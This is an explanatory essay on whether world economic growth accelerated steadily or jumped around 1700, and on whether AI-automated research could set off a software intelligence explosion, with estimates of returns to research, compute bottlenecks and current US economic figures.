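The world economy grows much faster today than it did in the Middle Ages, but researchers disagree about how this came about. Kremer and Roodman see a single process that accelerated over 12,000 years, with the Industrial Revolution as part of it. Most economic historians see a jump from slow to fast growth when something changed in roughly the eighteenth century. If growth accelerated for millennia, it might well do so again, whereas a jump may not happen again. To choose between these accounts, researchers need growth rates from before 1700, which are very hard to estimate.

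### How researchers estimate ancient output

The earliest GWP figures in Roodman's series are population multiplied by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Because this holds income per person constant, early GWP grows at the same rate as population, so the GWP figures add no evidence about early growth beyond the population figures.

The assumption of constant income also affects the growth rate. Roodman mentions that living standards may have declined for much of history. If income per head halved over 5,000 years, GWP grew about 0.014 percentage points a year more slowly than population, which was itself growing by only about 0.04% a year.

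Most of the population figures come originally from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for the general public. The book gives totals for individual countries, often going back 2,000 years or more, although modern censuses only began in the late eighteenth century. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

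In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones estimated historical populations. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BCE, but the evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They give 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred their own world total for the year 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. If an exponential curve fits these figures well, it may only be recovering their assumption.

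Later datasets are not independent of the book. Guinnane found that Maddison changed only 23% of its figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. HYDE, a Dutch database that many researchers now use, also draws on it. In a 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's numbers for the period before 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Historians who work from surviving records disagree widely. Serious population estimates differ threefold for the Roman Empire under Augustus and twentyfold for the Americas in 1492, according to the blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*.

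Errors much smaller than these could change the conclusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks growth probably did accelerate, but he points out in a comment on Garfinkel's review that the evidence for faster growth after the year 1 would disappear if that year's population estimate were off by 50%. The table below shows a test of this on a smooth curve that the physicist Yakovenko fitted to the standard data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

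| | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Population on the fitted curve | 0.040% | 0.064% |
| The same, with 50% more people in the year 1 | 0.044% | 0.037% |

In the first row growth speeds up by more than half. In the second it slows down.

### Hanson's growth modes

The early data are so poor that curves of quite different shapes can fit them. The best-known alternative to a single accelerating curve comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) describes history as a series of exponential growth modes. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy, grows at its own steady rate, and eventually becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate.

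The formula for combining an old mode x with a new mode y is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The economy switches abruptly to the faster mode if a is large, and slowly if a is close to zero. These results are from Hanson's May 2000 version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Yearly growth | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BCE |
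| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because *a* is only 0.094 for this transition, compared with 2.4 for the transition to farming. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other. He also wonders whether the industrial mode is really about science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled roughly every 15 years since 1750.

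The fitted curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. However, the comparison favors the growth modes because their model has eight adjustable numbers, six for the three exponentials and two values of the parameter a, which is several more than a hyperbola has. The data consist of only 54 estimates covering two million years.

In Hanson's model, each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is as large as an earlier one, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson calls the results fantastic, but adds that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

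The timing is much less certain. If the current growth mode ends after as many doublings of the economy as hunting or farming did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler version that adds up four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth.

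Growth since publication provides another test of the model. With the values in the table, output should have risen about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but on Roodman's figures it only doubled. The model also predicted that growth would keep rising towards 11.6% a year as industry took over, which has not happened so far.

In the later post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expects a new growth mode within about a century, with the economy doubling every month or faster, but concedes that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor". His forecast rests on even less data than the fitted curve, because it extrapolates from two economic transitions and an earlier one in the growth of animal brains.

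### Garfinkel's tests and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel compared the two accounts using data from before the Industrial Revolution. Both accounts include a rise in growth after that, so the earlier period is what distinguishes them. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% from then on, a hyperbolic equation fitted to the whole series would still give a B above zero. Kremer's fit to the full record therefore cannot show that growth was accelerating all along.

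Garfinkel fitted the equation to world population data starting in 10,000 BCE, then refitted it as he added later data. With data up to 1700, the confidence range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero (exponential growth) but not Kremer's value of 1. B was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750.

This result depends on how he treated the data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people first took up farming. Without that interval, he again could not distinguish B from zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

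Garfinkel also looked at research that doesn't rely on McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists can estimate changes in a region's population by counting the bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains that date from each period. Most of these estimates show a short, large burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming. In many regions, population was then flat or falling. That looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth acceleration. Christiano was not convinced, because an accelerating process with a lot of random variation would also produce bursts. He also noted that when people change how they live, they change what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for the question.

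Roodman replied that much of the review tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. But any B above zero, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55, gives a singularity, so evidence that B is not 1 is not evidence against a singularity.

Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing for a B of 1 and had only partly revised the document. He then proposed a fairer test, in which the hyperbolic account fails if B for the years from 5000 BCE to 1700 is significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his own range for B is 0.5, though the data behind it start 5,000 years earlier. Taken at face value, the early data are compatible with steady growth and almost compatible with Roodman's curve, so they can't establish which is right.

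Roodman's second complaint was that unless a model specifies what its random errors should look like, any curve can fit any data, because the errors can absorb whatever the curve leaves unexplained. His own model specifies this, but Hanson's and Garfinkel's do not. Garfinkel accepted the point but doubted that better statistics could make up for such bad data. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, which would be consistent with his own difficulty with the nineteenth century.

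### One trend or a change of regime

Since the data are inconclusive, the choice between the two accounts depends largely on which seems more plausible to begin with. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials. He argues that people believe in the three exponentials mainly because they have always heard that there were two great revolutions.

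Garfinkel leans towards a change of growth regime, based on history rather than curve fitting. The Industrial Revolution happened in Britain, a small country. China had about 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, but historians see little innovation there at the time. This is odd if population determines the flow of ideas. Growth can also differ greatly between countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history because the two countries had different institutions.

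Energy is another of his examples. Before people used coal on a large scale, nearly all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Farmland therefore limited output in a way that it no longer does. On this view, growth rose because people removed an obstacle, and there may not be another that large.

Christiano replied that a few centuries hardly matter on this timescale. China might have industrialised by itself a few hundred years later, and a model of the whole world can treat the difference as chance. Roodman's simulations do vary this much. Garfinkel recalls that roughly a quarter of those starting in 10,000 BCE take off before the year 1. But a theory that allows for that much chance explains little about why industrialisation began when and where it did. Garfinkel came to think that the two accounts were at least comparably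 plausible.

### Population growth since 1700

The data are much better for the last three centuries, and here growth did follow a hyperbola for a long time. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960 was

world population = 180 billion / years left until 13 November 2026

Five weeks before the date on which von Foerster's formula predicts an infinite population, it gives nearly two trillion people. The actual population in 2023 was 8.06 billion.

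Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and found four phases.

| Period | Growth of world population |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Slowly accelerating, on a curve that reaches infinity in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Falling below the hyperbola, with a predicted peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

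(The doubling time uses the figure in the body of the paper, which fits its other results. The abstract gives a different one.)

The equation for the first two phases is

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. This is Roodman's equation with B set to 1 and no random shocks. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth looks exponential. As N rises, the second term takes over. Early exponential growth is thus compatible with a feedback loop that was still too weak to notice. It is also what McEvedy and Jones assumed, and Yakovenko's early figures come from HYDE, which draws on their book.

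The evidence for a break around 1700 is stronger. The same equation fits the later data only with different constants, and for a given population the new curve rises about four times as fast. This supports a change of regime over a single trend, but growth within the new regime kept accelerating for more than two centuries. Hanson's model of steady growth modes can explain that acceleration only as a long transition from one mode to the next.

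Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The dates don't match very well, since the two curves cross in 1693 and Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little for world growth before the nineteenth century. Garfinkel attributes much of the early surge to potatoes and maize, which reached Europe and Asia from the Americas and grew on land that was poor for wheat or rice. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time spread of crops between continents.

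Population also fell below the hyperbola earlier than the table suggests. Yakovenko's hyperbola implies about 8.5 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6 billion. On that curve, population growth would have risen from 1.7% a year in 1968 to 3.4% in 2000. Actual growth peaked in 1968 and then fell.

His forecast of a peak in 2030 looks doubtful. The population was still growing about 1% a year in 2020, and at that rate it would have passed 8.23 billion in 2025. A later and higher peak would not mean a return to hyperbolic growth.

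### The break around 1960

World output stopped accelerating at about the same time. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on Brad De Long's estimates, lists how long each doubling of the world economy took. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Doubling completed in | Time it took | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 years | 0.12% |
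| 1765 | 200 years | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 years | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 years | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 years | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 years | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 years | 3.5% |

The world economy took more than 20 years to double after 1975, according to the post's figures. If it had followed a hyperbolic path with Roodman's B of 0.55, the first four doublings after 1975 would have taken about 10, 7, 5 and 3 years, and the economy would have been 16 times its 1975 size by about 2000.

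One reading is that the pattern has ended. The economy may have finished changing from farming to industry, with growth then settling at the rate that industry allows. Or the world may be running out of great inventions, as a commenter on Garfinkel's review suggests, in which case growth will eventually fade. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who also commented, describes how either could happen. A new technology such as the tractor raises output a great deal on the first farms to use it, less on later ones, and not at all once every farm has one. Growth continues only as long as new technologies keep providing such boosts.

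The other reading is that something interrupted the pattern. Scott Alexander argues for this in the blog post *1960*, which he based on a conversation with Christiano and labelled very speculative. Like Davidson, he blames the demographic transition. He argues that machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but "tractors can't invent things", so more output no longer meant more inventors.

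Davidson dates the end of the loop to around 1880 in the richer countries, while Alexander dates it to around 1960 for the world as a whole. Alexander thinks Britain left its accelerating path by about 1900. Poorer countries that were catching up also raised world growth after 1940.

The interruption reading has the advantage that a known cause occurred at roughly the right time. But if ideas also became harder to find, growth would accelerate again only if AI added researchers faster than research got harder.

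### What the history implies for AI

Davidson argued that if the loop was only interrupted, AI could restart it. In Alexander's version, money would buy researchers directly instead of first feeding a larger population, and growth would accelerate until something else ran short.

If the pattern of accelerating growth has ended, or never existed before 1700, there is no old trend for AI to resume. AI could still raise growth, but the evidence for that would have to come from what AI can do rather than from past growth. In Hanson's account, AI might begin a new growth mode, and *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, names his paper as the main attempt to explore that possibility. Garfinkel thinks that someone who fully accepted the growth modes, and knew only that growth had jumped twice, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. When that jump would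 come, and whether AI would cause it, cannot be inferred from the history.

The two sides differ less in practice than their argument suggests. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than many people supposed. Christiano says that extrapolating from history only gets him to "maybe, maybe not", and that this would hardly change if he were wrong about the early data. AI Impacts, a research group, finds it unclear in *Historical economic growth trends* whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown deserves more weight.

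If archaeologists established with better data that population grew at a steady rate from 5000 BCE to 1700, proponents of a singularity would lose their longest precedent for accelerating growth. They could still keep their theory, because it can produce steady growth in a farming economy and explosive growth in an automated one.

In Kremer's model, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises population by 1/(1−α) per cent, where 1−α is the weight of land in production. If population then sets the amount of research in the idea production function, growth accelerates only if

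r > 1 − α

where r is again the returns to research. Suppose that r was 0.32, as in the modern American economy, and that land had a weight of one third. The two sides are then almost equal, so technology and population grow at a nearly constant rate for thousands of years. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data.

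Suppose instead that machines do all the work, including research, and that land and other fixed inputs have a weight of only one tenth. The test is then whether r exceeds 0.1, and 0.32 is well above that. Nobody knows what r was in the ancient world, and an r estimated from human researchers may not apply to AI. But in this model, the growth rate of a farming society 5,000 years ago depends largely on how much it relied on land, and an automated economy might rely on land far less.

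## Can AI research speed itself up without more computing power?

Forecasts of the fastest AI progress assume that AI systems will improve AI software, so that the same chips can run more automated researchers, which then improve the software again. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It doesn't depend on economic growth, and it could begin before AI had much effect on GDP. Whether it is possible depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. For both factors, some published estimates are favorable to an explosion and others are not.

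### When the loop accelerates

Once AI does all the research, progress on a fixed number of chips accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^λ, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as many ideas, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(β − λ) × time for the last doubling

If λ is 1, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before when r is 1.2, and 135% as long when r is 0.7.

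In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect that once AI takes over AI research, software will become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its effective limits. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so they equate these gains with 6 to 16 years of progress. The next table applies the doubling formula to both ends of their range, assuming that λ is 1, the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling takes a month.

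| r | Time to become 10^6 times as efficient | Time to become 10^16 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 years | 1.7 million years |
| 1 | 20 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 9 months |
| 1.9 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

If r is clearly above 1, software reaches its limits within months, wherever those limits are. This is why Eth and Davidson could argue that fully automated AI research might quickly produce dramatically better systems. If r is clearly below 1, AI still improves AI, but progress slows over time. The table leaves out the time needed to train each new generation of models. With r at 1.9, the twentieth doubling would take about an hour and a half, which is too short to train a large model.

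Davidson and Houlden gave each uncertain quantity, including r, a wide range of values and ran many simulations. The research supplement to *AI 2027* relies less on r and more on how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI. Davidson and Houlden place its forecast on the more aggressive side.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The earlier figure of 0.38 for the US economy came from dividing growth in ideas by growth in research effort, which works if both growth rates are steady. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more complex statistical ones, including some that allow for random jumps in progress.

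Erdil and colleagues tried one of these methods on American productivity since 1948, where the data are unusually good, and got an r of about 0.25. Simple division gives 0.27. But productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information for telling λ and β apart. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is fairly precise only if we already assume that research effort drives growth.

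Software is harder to measure. For the chess program Stockfish, researchers converted playing strength into efficiency, counting a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling. It is less clear whose work to count as research effort. If a program's efficiency doubles every year while the number of people working on it quadruples, r is 0.5. But if its programmers take most of their ideas from a wider field that grows by 41% a year, and that field is counted instead, r is 2. A new field usually starts with very few people, so a narrow measure of effort tends to grow faster and give a lower r.

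Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied these methods to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). The margins of error were large, and overall the estimates lay on both sides of 1.

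They also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022, when it released ChatGPT. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research and staff one third, r is 0.96.

Both measures of effort leave out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision research, and OpenAI often draws on academic work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r. The measure of output is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume steady progress.

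They have deeper doubts about using this equation at all. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, not by factors of a thousand. They also share Ord's concern that it measures the amount of AI labour but not its quality. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be of little use to a laboratory. A few very capable systems, however, might be worth more than any number of ordinary ones.

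The agreement between different papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his Epoch colleagues published in 2024, and Whitfill co-wrote several of the later studies. For now, the evidence is compatible with an r moderately above or below 1, and the table above shows how much that difference matters.

### Experiments need chips

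AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but it isn't clear how much that would help.

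Ho and Whitfill show how much this could change the result. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between chips and researchers is 1, doubling the number of researchers alone raises research effort by only 26%. The feedback loop is then a third as strong, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Their estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which is well short of 3 and equivalent to 0.4 to 0.6 after the correction.

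The answer is different if σ is not 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case.

| Elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers | Condition for an explosion with a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight of researchers is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves (β is below 0) |

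If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. For each 1% fall in its relative price, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and chips substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

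Their other calculation assumes that AI companies have to test new methods at close to the size of their largest models. The relevant input is then the number of these experiments a company can run, not its raw computing power. Models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Yet wages fell as a share of spending, which suggests that the companies could not replace expensive experiments with cheaper staff. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

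The same spending data support opposite conclusions. A falling share for wages suggests that the other input substitutes easily for labor if that input got cheaper, but hardly at all if it got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these conclusions. The version based on raw computing power has better data, but adding model size to the calculation completely changed its estimate, which should have stayed the same.

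Neither estimate settles the question. They come from only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. This assumption matters most for the version based on experiments, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant. If the companies actually ran fewer as the cost rose, σ was higher than this version suggests.

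The more optimistic result is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where their own theory makes an explosion implausible. With a standard error of about 0.1, the estimate is also too close to 1 to establish whether σ is above or below it.

A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That figure follows from the earlier formula for perfecting some tasks if chips and researchers have equal weight. If chips have a weight of two thirds, the limit falls to about eight times, and with equal weights and a σ of 0.5 it is only two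 times. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch says nobody has a good estimate of σ.

### Algorithms that need larger models

Better software might also be of limited use without more chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and test. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

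Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. T is the computing power used for training, A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms improve the model until A reaches T, after which they have no effect unless computing power also increases.

They also suggest that the past may be misleading because companies expected more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that worked best in small training runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent, but the potential gain is unknown.

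### Adding up the feedback effects

The disagreement over r and σ concerns AI that can already replace human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research. They draw AI development as a network of arrows, each representing the effect of one quantity on another. They calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its arrows.

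In the main loop, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research makes software more efficient. With training chips and human staff held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. They set r at 1 because software efficiency, staff and chips had all been roughly tripling every year. Each extra ECI point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate.

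The actual figure comes from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, below the 15% required, which puts the loop's strength a little under 0.6. If it stayed there and other inputs kept growing, software would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without the loop, but there would be no self-sustaining acceleration.

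This calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, as the next table shows. The first row has the published figures, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 8% | 9% |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
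| Staff have a weight of only one third in research | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

The third and fourth rows are strong reasons to think that 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and that making staff more productive speeds up only part of research. The last row is a reason to think that 9% may be too low, because the gain per point has probably been rising, and an average over more than a year may hide a stronger loop today.

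In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be short or limited to certain tasks. Suppose two parts of AI training each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Total efficiency can then at most double, because the other part needs as much computing power as before. Or AI might become extremely good at easily checked tasks, such as writing code and proving theorems, without improving as fast at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one.

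Rising revenue could strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that with these economic effects, automating 13% of tasks throughout the economy would be enough for explosive growth, if σ between tasks is 1. But this growth would involve building more chips, so the result is not evidence that software could improve explosively without more chips.

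*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper from making it able to do new tasks. Most work on r considers only the first. In the paper's model, a 1% improvement in technology also reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. Once those tasks limit research, the rule from Jones and Tonetti's model implies that output rises by μ/(1−σ) per cent, where σ now refers to substitution between tasks. With r at 1.2 and σ at 0.5, progress accelerates if μ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3. The paper leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't answer the objection about computing power.

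### What AI already contributes to AI research

AI companies have published several figures on how much AI helps with their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect the following, along with a survey by METR.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using Claude, April 2026 | About 4-fold | Anthropic, from a survey of its staff |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8-fold | Anthropic |
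| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding, six months to July 2026 | Up 100-fold | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using AI, early 2026 | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Technical workers surveyed by METR |

Everything in the table from Anthropic and OpenAI is self-reported, and the METR survey relies on workers' own impressions, which can be unreliable. A METR experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them less productive.

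The figures also don't measure the pace of AI progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could mean a rise from 0.01% of its research computing to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications for the loop. The figures do show that AI companies now use AI heavily in their research, and much more than they did a year earlier.

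Public contests to improve AI software provide more direct evidence. In one, people compete to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. AI systems helped with only four of these records, all of them recent. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each by making existing steps run more efficiently, whereas Muon, a new training method devised by people, saved 21%.

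AI agents can find improvements by trying many small changes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a similar problem for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

Cunningham and Shetty compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. It picks them faster and more cheaply than a person, then has nothing left to do until a taller robot arrives or people discover something new. They estimate that an agent's work on a problem is worth roughly a week to a month of a professional's time, but running the agent again doesn't add another month. Most models of an intelligence explosion instead treat a second AI researcher as equivalent to a second person.

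A later METR experiment is consistent with this. It compared the cost of having people and AI agents speed up the same kind of training. Each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 with people. Agents were cheaper at first, but they made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact limit is uncertain.

This evidence weakens the case that an explosion is already under way, but not the case that one could happen later. The loop can still sustain itself if each generation of agents can find enough improvements to make the next one better by a larger amount. Whether it does depends on how many easily found improvements remain, which nobody can observe in advance.

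Two papers from September 2026 reach a similar position. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judges that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explains why the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether AI has crossed it. It defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease, that is above 1 if the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be very fast while this number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

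### The measurements that would settle it

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast software efficiency has been improving (current estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year). They also ask how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would give a better estimate of r. Finally, they ask what share of technical advances AI produced, which would help replace surveys of how productive people feel.

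Measuring how better AI affects research requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign teams a newer or older model and compare how much each group improves the software. If the newer model scored one ECI point higher, the experiment could directly test the 15% threshold, although the company would need many teams to detect a difference that small. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how much software progress comes from better training data, because an explosion would be less likely if most of the progress comes from data.

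The ideal test of the computing-power objection would vary the number of researchers and the supply of chips independently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But a doubling is too small to tell the theories apart, because few managers could estimate its effect accurately enough. If chips and researchers have equal weight, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 33% with a σ of 0.5, 41% with a σ of 1, and 47% with Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58.

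With a hundred times as many researchers, research effort would rise about 2-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold respectively. No company can hire that many people for a test, but it could assign a hundred times as many AI agents to a problem while keeping the number of chips for experiments fixed. If progress levelled off, the company would then have to give the agents more chips to find out why. If progress resumed, a lack of computing power had been holding the agents back. If it didn't, they had probably run out of ideas they were capable of finding.

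## What current economic data show

AI companies hold most of the data on how much AI speeds up their own research, but figures for output, wages and interest rates are public. The American economy is growing a little faster than in the 2010s, companies are spending far more on data centres, and workers receive a smaller share of income than at any time since 1947. These figures don't show explosive growth, but they are a poor guide to 2050 because most of the models predict nearly normal growth in the early years.

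The table compares what three positions expect with the latest American figures. Some entries are inferences from the models, not published forecasts.

| Sign | Small gains or slow adoption | Weak links, with past patterns continuing | Fast, broad automation | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | Near its recent rate | Slightly faster each decade | Above 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks | 2.3% (nonfarm business, year to the third quarter of 2026) |
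| Growth in output per hour | Up by about 0.1 points | Slightly faster each decade | Rises with output | 2.1% (same period) |
| Capital's share of income | Little change | Rises slowly | Heads towards 100% | 47%, a record |
| Computing's share of GDP | Little change | Flat or falling, unless computers take over new tasks | Rises steeply | About 3% |
| Investment | A boom that fades if returns disappoint | Grows with output | A large part of GWP goes into AI | Four companies plan $725 billion for 2026 |
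| Long-term real interest rate | Little change | Little change | Far higher, if investors see it coming | 2.75% (March 2026) |

### Output and productivity in 2025 and 2026

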